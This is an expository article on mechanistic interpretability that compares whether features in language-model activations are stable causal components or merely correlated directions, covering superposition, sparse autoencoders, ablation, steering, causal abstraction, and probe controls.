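# Interpretability features: stable causal components or correlated directions in activation space?

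## What a feature is and what the two readings claim

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, and much of it describes a network's internal activity in terms of features. A feature is a unit of that activity to which researchers attach a concept, such as "mentions Paris", "is in Arabic" or "is being polite". Researchers disagree about what these units are. A feature could be a working part of the network that they can find again, remove and edit with predictable results. It could instead be a direction in a space of numbers, where the value along that direction rises and falls with the concept but has no role of its own. The answer matters to anyone who monitors a model by watching a feature or tries to change the model by deleting one.

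### Activations, the residual stream and logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The usual design, the transformer, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies a simple nonlinear function. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

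*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that much interpretability research now uses. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that each layer updates. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, does its own computation, and adds the result back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

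After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has a column for each token in the vocabulary. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses a token's logit, or raw score, as the dot product of the final vector h with that token's column u. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations, and an activation's score on a direction d is the dot product h·d. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) lays out a view in which the direction represents the meaning and the size of the score represents something like strength or certainty. The formula for logits shows how a direction can track a concept without affecting the related logit. Adding d, scaled by a number α, to the final vector changes the logit of "Paris" by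 α(d·u), ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation. If d is at right angles to u, that logit does not change, however closely the score on d tracks the topic of Paris in the text. For directions at earlier layers, the effect also passes through every layer in between, so researchers have to measure it.

### Neurons, mean differences and probes

The most obvious candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single coordinate of an activation. Whether this is a sensible choice depends on the part of the network. In a transformer layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which sets the coordinates apart from all other directions in the same space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it,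 and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would give it entirely different coordinates without changing the network's behavior.

A researcher has to search for directions in the residual stream. With labelled texts, the quickest method is a difference of means. The researcher averages the activations on texts about Paris, subtracts the average on comparable texts about other cities, and scales the result to length one. The same method works with single words instead of averages, so subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a gender direction.

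A probe uses the same labels to train a simple classifier. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) has the standard version, logistic regression, which in the notation used here is

P(concept present | h) = σ(h·w)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weight vector w until the predictions fit the labels, and the direction of w is then the feature. The two methods can return different directions from the same texts, because a probe also exploits correlations among coordinates that a plain average ignores. Both presuppose that the researcher already has the concept in hand. Both also pick up whatever else the labels happen to mark: if the Paris texts contain more French surnames than the others, so, in a sense, does the direction.

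### Superposition and the move to learned dictionaries

Neurons need no labels, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A circuit diagram made of them is nearly unreadable, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relations.

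The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, five features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, its score, the dot product with its own direction, is 1. The two neighbouring features score 0.31 and the two far ones −0.81, although they are absent. These false scores are called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every score and setting negative results to zero removes the interference and leaves only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, each scores 0.19 and the feature between them scores 0.62, so the same procedure removes both active features and leaves one that is absent.

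Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Most concepts seem to be sparse. For example, most sentences do not mention Paris. High-dimensional spaces also help a great deal, because they have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest in the superposition paper that a network that uses superposition noisily simulates a larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron.

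Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, for a reason unrelated to superposition.

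If superposition is real, an n-dimensional activation space holds more than n features, so no set of n axes can separate them. Researchers need a dictionary with more entries than dimensions. But an activation of 512 numbers can be decomposed into, say, 4,096 dictionary entries in infinitely many ways. To make the problem solvable, researchers look for a sparse decomposition, one that uses only a few entries. This reasoning moved much of the field from neurons to learned dictionaries, though some researchers have recently gone back to neurons.

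The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler model that researchers train on the activations of the first. Each dictionary entry i, or SAE feature, has an encoder vector eᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ. With offsets b and cᵢ, which training also sets, the version that Bricken and colleagues used computes how active each entry is and then rebuilds the activation:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

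ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry stays off unless the activation matches its encoder vector well enough. Training minimises, on average over a very large number of activations (8 billion in this case),

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets how much the second counts relative to the first. The decoder vectors have length one, since otherwise longer vectors with smaller values of fᵢ would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that this penalty also shrinks the values of entries that ought to be active. Later designs avoid this in various ways. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps a fixed number of entries for each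 input. Finally, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which an entry is active and writes a description, which becomes its label.

The loss does not depend on what the model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because they could then use effects on the output as an independent check. But it also means that training does not favour units the model uses over units that merely compress the data well. They avoided stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because these might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

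### Ablation, steering and interchange on a "Paris" feature

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change it and watch the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, have a convenient pair of prompts: "The capital of France is", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". Suppose that someone has found a "Paris" direction d, and that the activation at the last token scores 6 on it for the France prompt and 0.5 for the Germany prompt. (The numbers are invented.)

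Ablation removes the feature:

h′ = h − (h·d) d

The score on the France prompt drops from 6 to 0, and the part of the activation at right angles to d doesn't change. If the logit of "Paris" falls, the model's answer depended on the part that was removed, at least for this prompt. Some researchers set the score to its average over many texts instead of zero, because zero may be an unusual value.

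Steering adds to the feature:

h′ = h + αd

With α = 10, the score on the Germany prompt rises from 0.5 to 10.5, and the model may now answer "Paris". But ordinary text may never produce a score that high. Clamping, a method closely related to steering, holds an SAE feature at a chosen value whatever the input.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, borrows its value from another input. The researcher runs the France prompt, records the activation h_F, then runs the Germany prompt and replaces only the part of its activation h_G that lies along d:

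h′ = h_G + (h_F·d − h_G·d) d

The score goes from 0.5 to 6, a value the model produced by itself. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the transferred part carried something relevant to the answer. But the result combines a French score with an otherwise German activation, and the model may never produce that combination on its own.

SAE features need some extra care. The reconstruction ĥ never matches h exactly, so if a researcher edits the dictionary entries and feeds the rebuilt vector to the model, the output changes partly because of the edit and partly because the reconstruction error has gone missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error, which for a single feature is

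h′ = h + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ

where fᵢ′ is the new value. Setting fᵢ′ to zero is the SAE version of ablation. It is a different operation from the ablation above, even for the same direction, because fᵢ comes from the encoder and generally differs from the score h·dᵢ. Other entries overlap with dᵢ, and what they contribute along it stays in.

### The component reading and the correlation reading

The component reading holds that a feature is a part the network computes with, that researchers can recover it, and that changing it has a consistent effect. Its boldest early statement is the first of three claims in *Zoom In*: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." Olah and colleagues, writing about image networks, added that features correspond to directions, that weights connect them into circuits, and that analogous features form in different models. They called these claims speculative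 but saw value in stating a strong version. The arithmetic provides a decent argument for this reading. Most of what a network does is linear, and a later layer can detect anything that has its own direction with a single dot product, so directions are an efficient format for intermediate results. The superposition paper also gives the idea an exact meaning, in which features would be the neurons of the simulated larger network.

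The claim that features are components can apply to some features or to all of them. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak hypothesis, that directions represent some or many of the features a network uses, from a strong one, that directions represent nearly all of them. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. A good case that the "Paris" feature is a component would not settle whether the strong version is true.

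The correlation reading holds that a feature is a direction that tracks a concept in the data without being a distinct part of the computation. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues located most of the semantic information in "the entire space of activations, rather than the individual units". Their argument was about individual neurons and is compatible with a defense of learned directions, but a similar doubt applies to directions. If an activation holds a lot of information about its input, a capable enough method can read out many things that the network does not necessarily use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

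Paris, France, the Eiffel Tower and French surnames often occur together in the data, which makes the problem worse, because a direction fitted to any one of them will tend to score on the rest. Olah and colleagues noted early on that researchers lacked clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Smith suggests, more radically, that circuits may be primary and features sometimes a residue of them. A chess program can move its knights correctly using a collection of heuristics, without containing the rule for knights as a separate item. A direction that correlates with the rule would then be a by-product of those heuristics.

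A direction that correlates strongly with a property can still be useful for detecting it, as long as the inputs stay similar to those on which researchers found the direction.

Many working researchers probably hold a position between the two readings, that a feature is a useful description and one of several possible ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) call the output of an SAE a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" because, as their title says, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. An example adapted from Smith shows how several descriptions can fit the same activations. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions, all six at right angles. A dictionary with six entries reconstructs every activation perfectly, with two entries active at strength 1. So does a dictionary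 with nine entries, one for each combination, with a single entry active at strength √2. The sparsity penalty is 2λ with six entries and about 1.4λ with nine, so the SAE loss favours the nine even if every later layer treats colour and shape separately. In that case, labelling an entry "red circle" would accurately describe when it is active but would be misleading about how the model works.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, state the middle position more carefully. They argue that evidence narrows the possible descriptions to a class that no available test can tell apart. The size of that class depends on which tests one can run, since a new test can separate descriptions that earlier tests could not. They also resist the purely practical view that success on the task at hand is enough, because success in one setting does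 not by itself show when it will carry over to another.

### Four questions about one feature

Much of the argument between the two readings conflates properties that can vary independently. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature may predict sentiment, be used to steer sentiment, or mediate the model's own decision about sentiment, and that each claim needs its own tests. It helps to ask four questions about any feature, one each on detection, use, uniqueness and consistency.

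Detection concerns which inputs the feature's activity is associated with. The "Paris" feature might respond to the city, to capitals in general, to anything French, or to any point in a text where "Paris" is a likely next word. A label that fits the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly doesn't rule out most of these possibilities.

A model uses a feature if its ordinary computation depends on it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, distinguishes features that a network uses from those it only represents. Interventions are the natural test, but they can mislead in both directions. Ablating a used feature may change nothing because another part of the network does the same job. Editing an unused feature may have a large effect because the edit activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

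A feature is unique, or identifiable, if the evidence distinguishes it from its rivals, apart from harmless differences such as the order or scale of the dictionary entries. A model can use a feature that isn't identifiable. For example, if later layers use a whole two-dimensional plane, ablating along any axis in it will have an effect, but many pairs of axes describe the plane equally well.

A feature is consistent if the same change to it has the same effect in different contexts. Smith, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network and sees no particular reason to expect this use to be fixed. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found SAE features that seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural, though the texts that activated them most suggested something narrower. The "Paris" feature might likewise promote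 the answer "Paris" after a question about capitals and "Texas" after the words "a small town called Paris,".

Joshi and colleagues order causal claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Associations are on the lowest rung (does the score on d go with the answer "Paris"?). The effects of interventions are on the middle rung (does changing the score change the answer, on average over some set of prompts?). Counterfactuals about a single case are on the top rung (would this prompt have got another answer if the score had been different?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. Detection is on the lowest rung, while the other three questions need evidence from a higher rung or assumptions in its place.

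| Question | The component reading predicts | The correlation reading predicts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: what does the feature respond to? | The concept, even on unusual inputs | The concept on ordinary text, with errors once its usual companions are missing | Probes, descriptions tested on new text, random controls |
| Use: does the model's ordinary computation depend on it? | Interventions have specific effects by the model's usual route | Interventions have weak or unspecific effects, or work through a hidden pathway | Ablation, steering, interchange interventions, weights |
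| Uniqueness: does the evidence single it out? | Repeated and independent analyses return the same feature | Many different sets of features fit equally well | Theory, models with known features, retrained SAEs |
| Consistency: is its effect the same across contexts? | The same edit has the same kind of effect on new prompts | The effect changes with the prompt and the size of the edit | Steering and ablation across many contexts, lasting edits |

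The middle position matches the component reading on use, at least for some features, and the correlation reading on uniqueness. It makes no firm prediction about consistency. Detection is the least helpful test for telling the readings apart, because all sides expect a well-chosen feature to track its concept on ordinary text.

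## What theory says can be identified from activations and interventions

### A good probe can rely on coordinates the model ignores

A feature can track its concept almost perfectly while the model makes little use of it, and two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose that a concept c has the value 1 when a text is about Paris and −1 when it isn't, with equal probability, and that an activation has two coordinates:

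h₁ = c + noise with standard deviation 1

h₂ = c + noise with standard deviation 0.5

The noise is normally distributed and independent. The rest of the model reads only the first coordinate, so its output is y = h₁.

The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its shift divided by the variance of its noise, which gives 1/1 = 1 for h₁ and 1/0.25 = 4 for h₂. The probe therefore points along (1, 4) and predicts c correctly 98.7% of the time. A probe that used only h₁, as the later layers do, would be correct 84.1% of the time. The best probe is more accurate because it relies mostly on h₂, which is less noisy but which the later layers don't use.

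The mismatch shows up when we change the activation. The vector (1, 4) has length √17, about 4.12, so a unit step along it moves h₁, and with it the output, by only 1/4.12 = 0.24. A unit step along h₁ moves the output by 1. Deleting h₂ doesn't change the output, although a probe on h₂ alone would be right 97.7% of the time. Ablating the probe's direction only lowers the average output on Paris texts from 1 to 0.71, so it doesn't remove the concept from the output.

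More data or a better classifier would not help, because (1, 4) is already the combination that best predicts c. Training the probe does not use the output y.

### Features that always occur together

Reconstruction also can't separate directions that are always active together at the same strength. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions a for "Paris" and b for "France", and both are active at the same strength x in every text an SAE trains on. Every activation is then x(a + b). A dictionary with the entries a and b reconstructs it perfectly, and so does a dictionary with the single entry (a + b)/√2. The sparsity penalty is lower for the single entry, whose activity is 1.4x, than for the pair, whose activities total 2x. Later layers might use a to answer questions about capitals and b to choose a language, but nothing in the data separates the two. Texts with "France" but no "Paris"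 would separate them in principle, but if such texts are very rare, they add little to the loss, and the SAE may keep the combined entry.

If reconstruction is the only criterion, the features are much less constrained. Joshi and colleagues point out that the decoder can undo any invertible transformation of the encoder's output, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. Separate entries for speech and music could become two different blends of both. Sparsity rules out many of these blends but doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary, which is one reason retraining an SAE may return different features.

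Two concepts can be identified separately with data in which they do not always change together. Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which trains on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it recovers neither one separately. An intervention could separate them by adding the sentiment direction without the topic direction. But the researcher would first need to know the sentiment direction, and reconstruction does not identify it.

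### Different steering vectors with the same effect

If an intervention works, the output depends on something the researcher changed, but other directions might have worked just as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. Let J be the Jacobian from one layer to the logits, a matrix whose entries are the rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. For a small steering strength α,

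logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv for any number β, so v and v + βv₀ have the same first-order effect on every logit. In the two-dimensional example, J is (1, 0) and v₀ is (0, 1), so the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 4) all move the output by exactly 1.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't establish how many such vectors a real model has. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary, usually far more rows than the activation has coordinates, so its shape does not guarantee any nonzero vectors in its null space (the set of vectors that J maps to zero). Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the Jacobians of large networks are close to matrices of lower rank, in which case some directions have almost no effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt. For v and v + v₀ to be interchangeable in general, v₀ has to lie in the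 null space for every prompt of interest, so fewer vectors qualify as the number of prompts grows.

They tested the idea on two open-weight language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered with v, and with v plus a random unit vector at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the responses to 100 new prompts. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. In a larger run with 50 random vectors per trait, the average difference for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

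This evidence is weaker than it looks because the added vectors had length one, while v kept whatever length the averaging produced, which Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report. If v had length 10, for example, the added vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and we would not expect the behaviour to change. In a fairer comparison in an appendix, the added vectors were as long as v. They shifted the logits by 54% to 105% as much as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would have shifted them by almost nothing.

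Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that these shifts were still 27% to 53% smaller than those from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v both removes v and adds a new vector, so the total change is about √2 times as long. The shifts would therefore be about 29% smaller even if the model were equally sensitive to all directions. The reductions were 27% to 33% for Qwen and mostly larger for Llama, where v had a stronger effect than a typical vector of its length.

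A random vector is also a weak test. In Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations, the overlap between a random unit vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Suppose the model had exactly one direction for politeness. A random vector would barely overlap with it, so the politeness scores would stay the same. The test can therefore give the same result whether or not the direction is unique. A more convincing test would compute vectors that J maps to zero on many prompts and add those at full length. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead estimated the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so most of the space would appear to be null in any model of this size. Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction along which activations barely vary on ordinary text, as happens with hidden pathways.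 Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between their estimate and J.

They also compared two extraction methods, setting v against the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores differed by about 0.25 standard deviations at most. In the most striking case, sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. This result does not fit easily with the first-order argument. The part of the principal component that lies along v should push sentiment the wrong way, so the part at right angles to v would need a large enough effect to more than offset it. Another possibility is that neither vector changed sentiment much, which would also produce similar scores.

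Where a null space does exist, an extra condition can restore a unique answer. One option is to take the shortest vector with the required effect. This vector is unique because a component in the null space adds length without changing the effect. In the two-dimensional example it is (1, 0), the coordinate the model uses. Another option is to require the vector to match the average shift in natural data when c rises by 1. Both coordinates then rise by 1, which gives (1, 1). This vector describes how the concept appears in the activations rather than what the model uses. In a real model, the shortest vector also depends on how one measures length and on which prompts must show the effect.

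### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a whole network carries out a given higher-level computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, so that two matching pairs, or two mismatched ones, count as "same". An obvious algorithm has three steps:

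B₁ = whether the first two objects match

B₂ = whether the last two objects match

C = whether B₁ equals B₂

A network implements this algorithm if someone can translate the network's states and interventions into those of the algorithm so that two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The second is to translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. In symbols, τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states and ω translates interventions i. In the strictest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own, non-overlapping set of neurons.

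Geiger and colleagues built a small network that meets the strict version. Two of its hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ represent the first two objects. Both units are zero exactly when the objects match, so together they correspond to B₁. An interchange intervention can check this by running the network on an input with two matching pairs, for which the answer is "same", and copying in the values of these two units from an input whose first pair doesn't match. In the algorithm, this swap flips B₁ and changes the answer to "different", so the network must also answer "different". Under the definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a single disagreement refutes the proposed match. For imperfect matches, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a graded measure, interchange intervention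 accuracy, which is the share of such swaps on which the network and algorithm agree.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. In a network trained on the same task, researchers found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm, but they did find a match after rotating a layer's activations. The theory therefore allows an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activations before anyone assigns parts of them to variables. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm then depends on which class of maps one permits.

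They also connect the theory to representation, adopting the criteria that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The first two conditions correspond to detection and use. B₂ meets the third because setting it to "different" when the objects match produces the wrong answer expected from that error. A "Paris" feature would need to meet it too. If the feature were active on a text about Lyon, the model should make the mistakes expected from confusing Lyon with Paris.

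### A flexible enough map can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the alignment map, this notion of implementation is empty. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is a map under which they agree on every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
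- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about distinct activations almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in principle, because the last matrix may make some tokens impossible to output, but it seems to hold well enough in practice.

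The theorem is plausible because every input produces a distinct activation, so a flexible map can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the map can select an activation that leads to the required output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a record of its input.

The experiments support this. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, using an invertible neural network as the map. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained Pythia models that never learn the task, a result the theorem doesn't cover because these models violate its last assumption. In practice, a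 suitable map is not always easy to find. On the task with two pairs of objects, one of the three algorithms they tried stayed at about 50% even with flexible maps, probably because the maps were still too small.

Linear maps gave more sensible results than non-linear ones on the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues used, which has 410 million parameters. An eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's own performance but sometimes exceeded it, so a linear map may also perform part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say that they cannot justify the preference formally.

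Some independent evidence supports using a linear map. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. They did know of one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where a vector's direction stores a symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. A linear map is therefore a reasonable default for language models, but it remains an assumption.

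Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. The non-linear map failed on test sentences whose names did not appear in the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also think researchers should look to prediction and generalisation for a criterion. A successful interchange intervention is stronger evidence for a proposed feature if the researcher searched a narrow class of maps and then tested the result on unfamiliar prompts.

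Even a good class of maps may identify only groups of coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. They prove that every abstraction built on the blocks is preserved if one remixes the coordinates within each block in any invertible way and then reorders them, as long as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one such abstraction.

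When blocks mix, an edit that used to set one variable to a constant can come to depend on another variable. For example, two on-off variables, x₁ and x₂, can be recoded as y₁ and y₂, where y₁ is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they agree, and y₂ = x₂. The new pair contains all the information in the old one, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁. Zaghw and colleagues conclude that the stable unit of intervention is the complete block, such as a whole plane rather than one axis in it.

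### What each rung of the causal ladder needs

Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's ladder to refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If replacing an activation changes the refusal rate, this supports a claim about the effect of that edit on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the edited part is *the* refusal mechanism, because editing other parts might have the same effect, and the edit may fail on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). A counterfactual claim is about what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that got past it.

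A researcher can test a counterfactual in a neural network by rerunning the same prompt with an edited activation and the same random choices. This shows what that particular edit would have done. But to learn whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, the researcher also needs to know which change in the activation corresponds to "harmful", and what else should stay fixed when it changes.

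*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small network in which interventions rule out explanations that observations alone cannot. An input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Without intervention, the output could come from A alone, B alone, or both, and all three explanations fit perfectly. Preferring smaller explanations eliminates the third but does not decide between the first two. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 turns the output to 1, which rules out B alone, and the same test on B rules out A alone, leaving only the explanation that uses both. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

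Causal representation learning studies when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. Its basic negative result is that unlabelled observations never do so without further assumptions. To claim that a concept is decodable, a researcher needs only data in which the concept varies, and does not have to identify the hidden variables. To claim that an intervention changed only one named concept, the researcher needs a way to tell the concepts apart, usually observations from several settings in which different concepts change. A counterfactual claim also requires a structural model, which describes how the variables produce one another and what stays fixed in the individual case.

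Published interpretability claims often sound stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as claims on a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method reached. That figure depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which some researchers may not have intended.

How precisely a representation must be identified depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a two-class classifier needs the representation identified only up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift), because that keeps linearly separable classes separable. Steering requires identifying the right subspace, which is consistent with the result on blocks. Editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements, the strongest of these guarantees.

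## What a feature responds to: probes, descriptions and random controls

Detection is the easiest of the four questions to study, because it requires only activations and the texts that produced them. Researchers usually measure it by a probe's accuracy or, for SAE features, by how well a written description predicts when the feature is active. Both scores can be high even for a network that has learned nothing, so they mean little without a comparison.

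### Probes and their controls

A researcher trains a probe on some of the labelled texts and measures its accuracy on the rest. If half the texts are about Paris and the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations contain information about the topic in a form that a simple classifier can use. But the network may not have computed that information, because the residual stream starts from the token's own vector, and the word "Paris" is enough to identify the topic.

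Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, which it can do only by memorising the label for each word. If the probe predicts random labels nearly as well as it predicts parts of speech, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech.

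Another control keeps the probe and swaps the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotions, because they ran many tests without correcting for the number. The proposed remedy for interpretability is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If K of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

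p = (1 + K)/(B + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One such test used BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own vector. The probes used the average over a whole sentence, so they could learn which vectors belong to words like "terrible". Probes on the trained model did somewhat better in later layers, though not significantly, and a test with only 1,000 sentences might have missed a modest advantage. Probes for parts of speech did clearly better on the trained model's middle layers than on the random copies.

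A third test measured how well the latitude and longitude of named places could be read from Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the copies kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) and had only the layers above them randomised. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers ended well above that. Location was therefore easier to read after the trained layers than after random ones, but much of the information was already in the embeddings.

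None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes the information and measures whether the model's predictions change. Ablating a single direction is usually not enough. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, a new probe is still right 77% of the time after the best probe's direction, (1, 4), is ablated. Researchers therefore train a new probe, ablate its direction too, and repeat until probes do no better than guessing. If the predictions barely change, the model was not relying on the information that linear probes could read. A large change is harder to interpret, because the ablated directions may also have carried other information. Ablating the same number of random directions gives a baseline for the effect of that loss.

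### How automated descriptions get their scores

With tens of thousands of SAE features to describe, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. A second model then receives each description and some new texts, and predicts the feature's activity on them.

Researchers commonly score the predictions in three ways. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the second model predicts a value for every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, it judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label. Detection and fuzzing scores are often reported as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive texts, so guessing scores 0.5.

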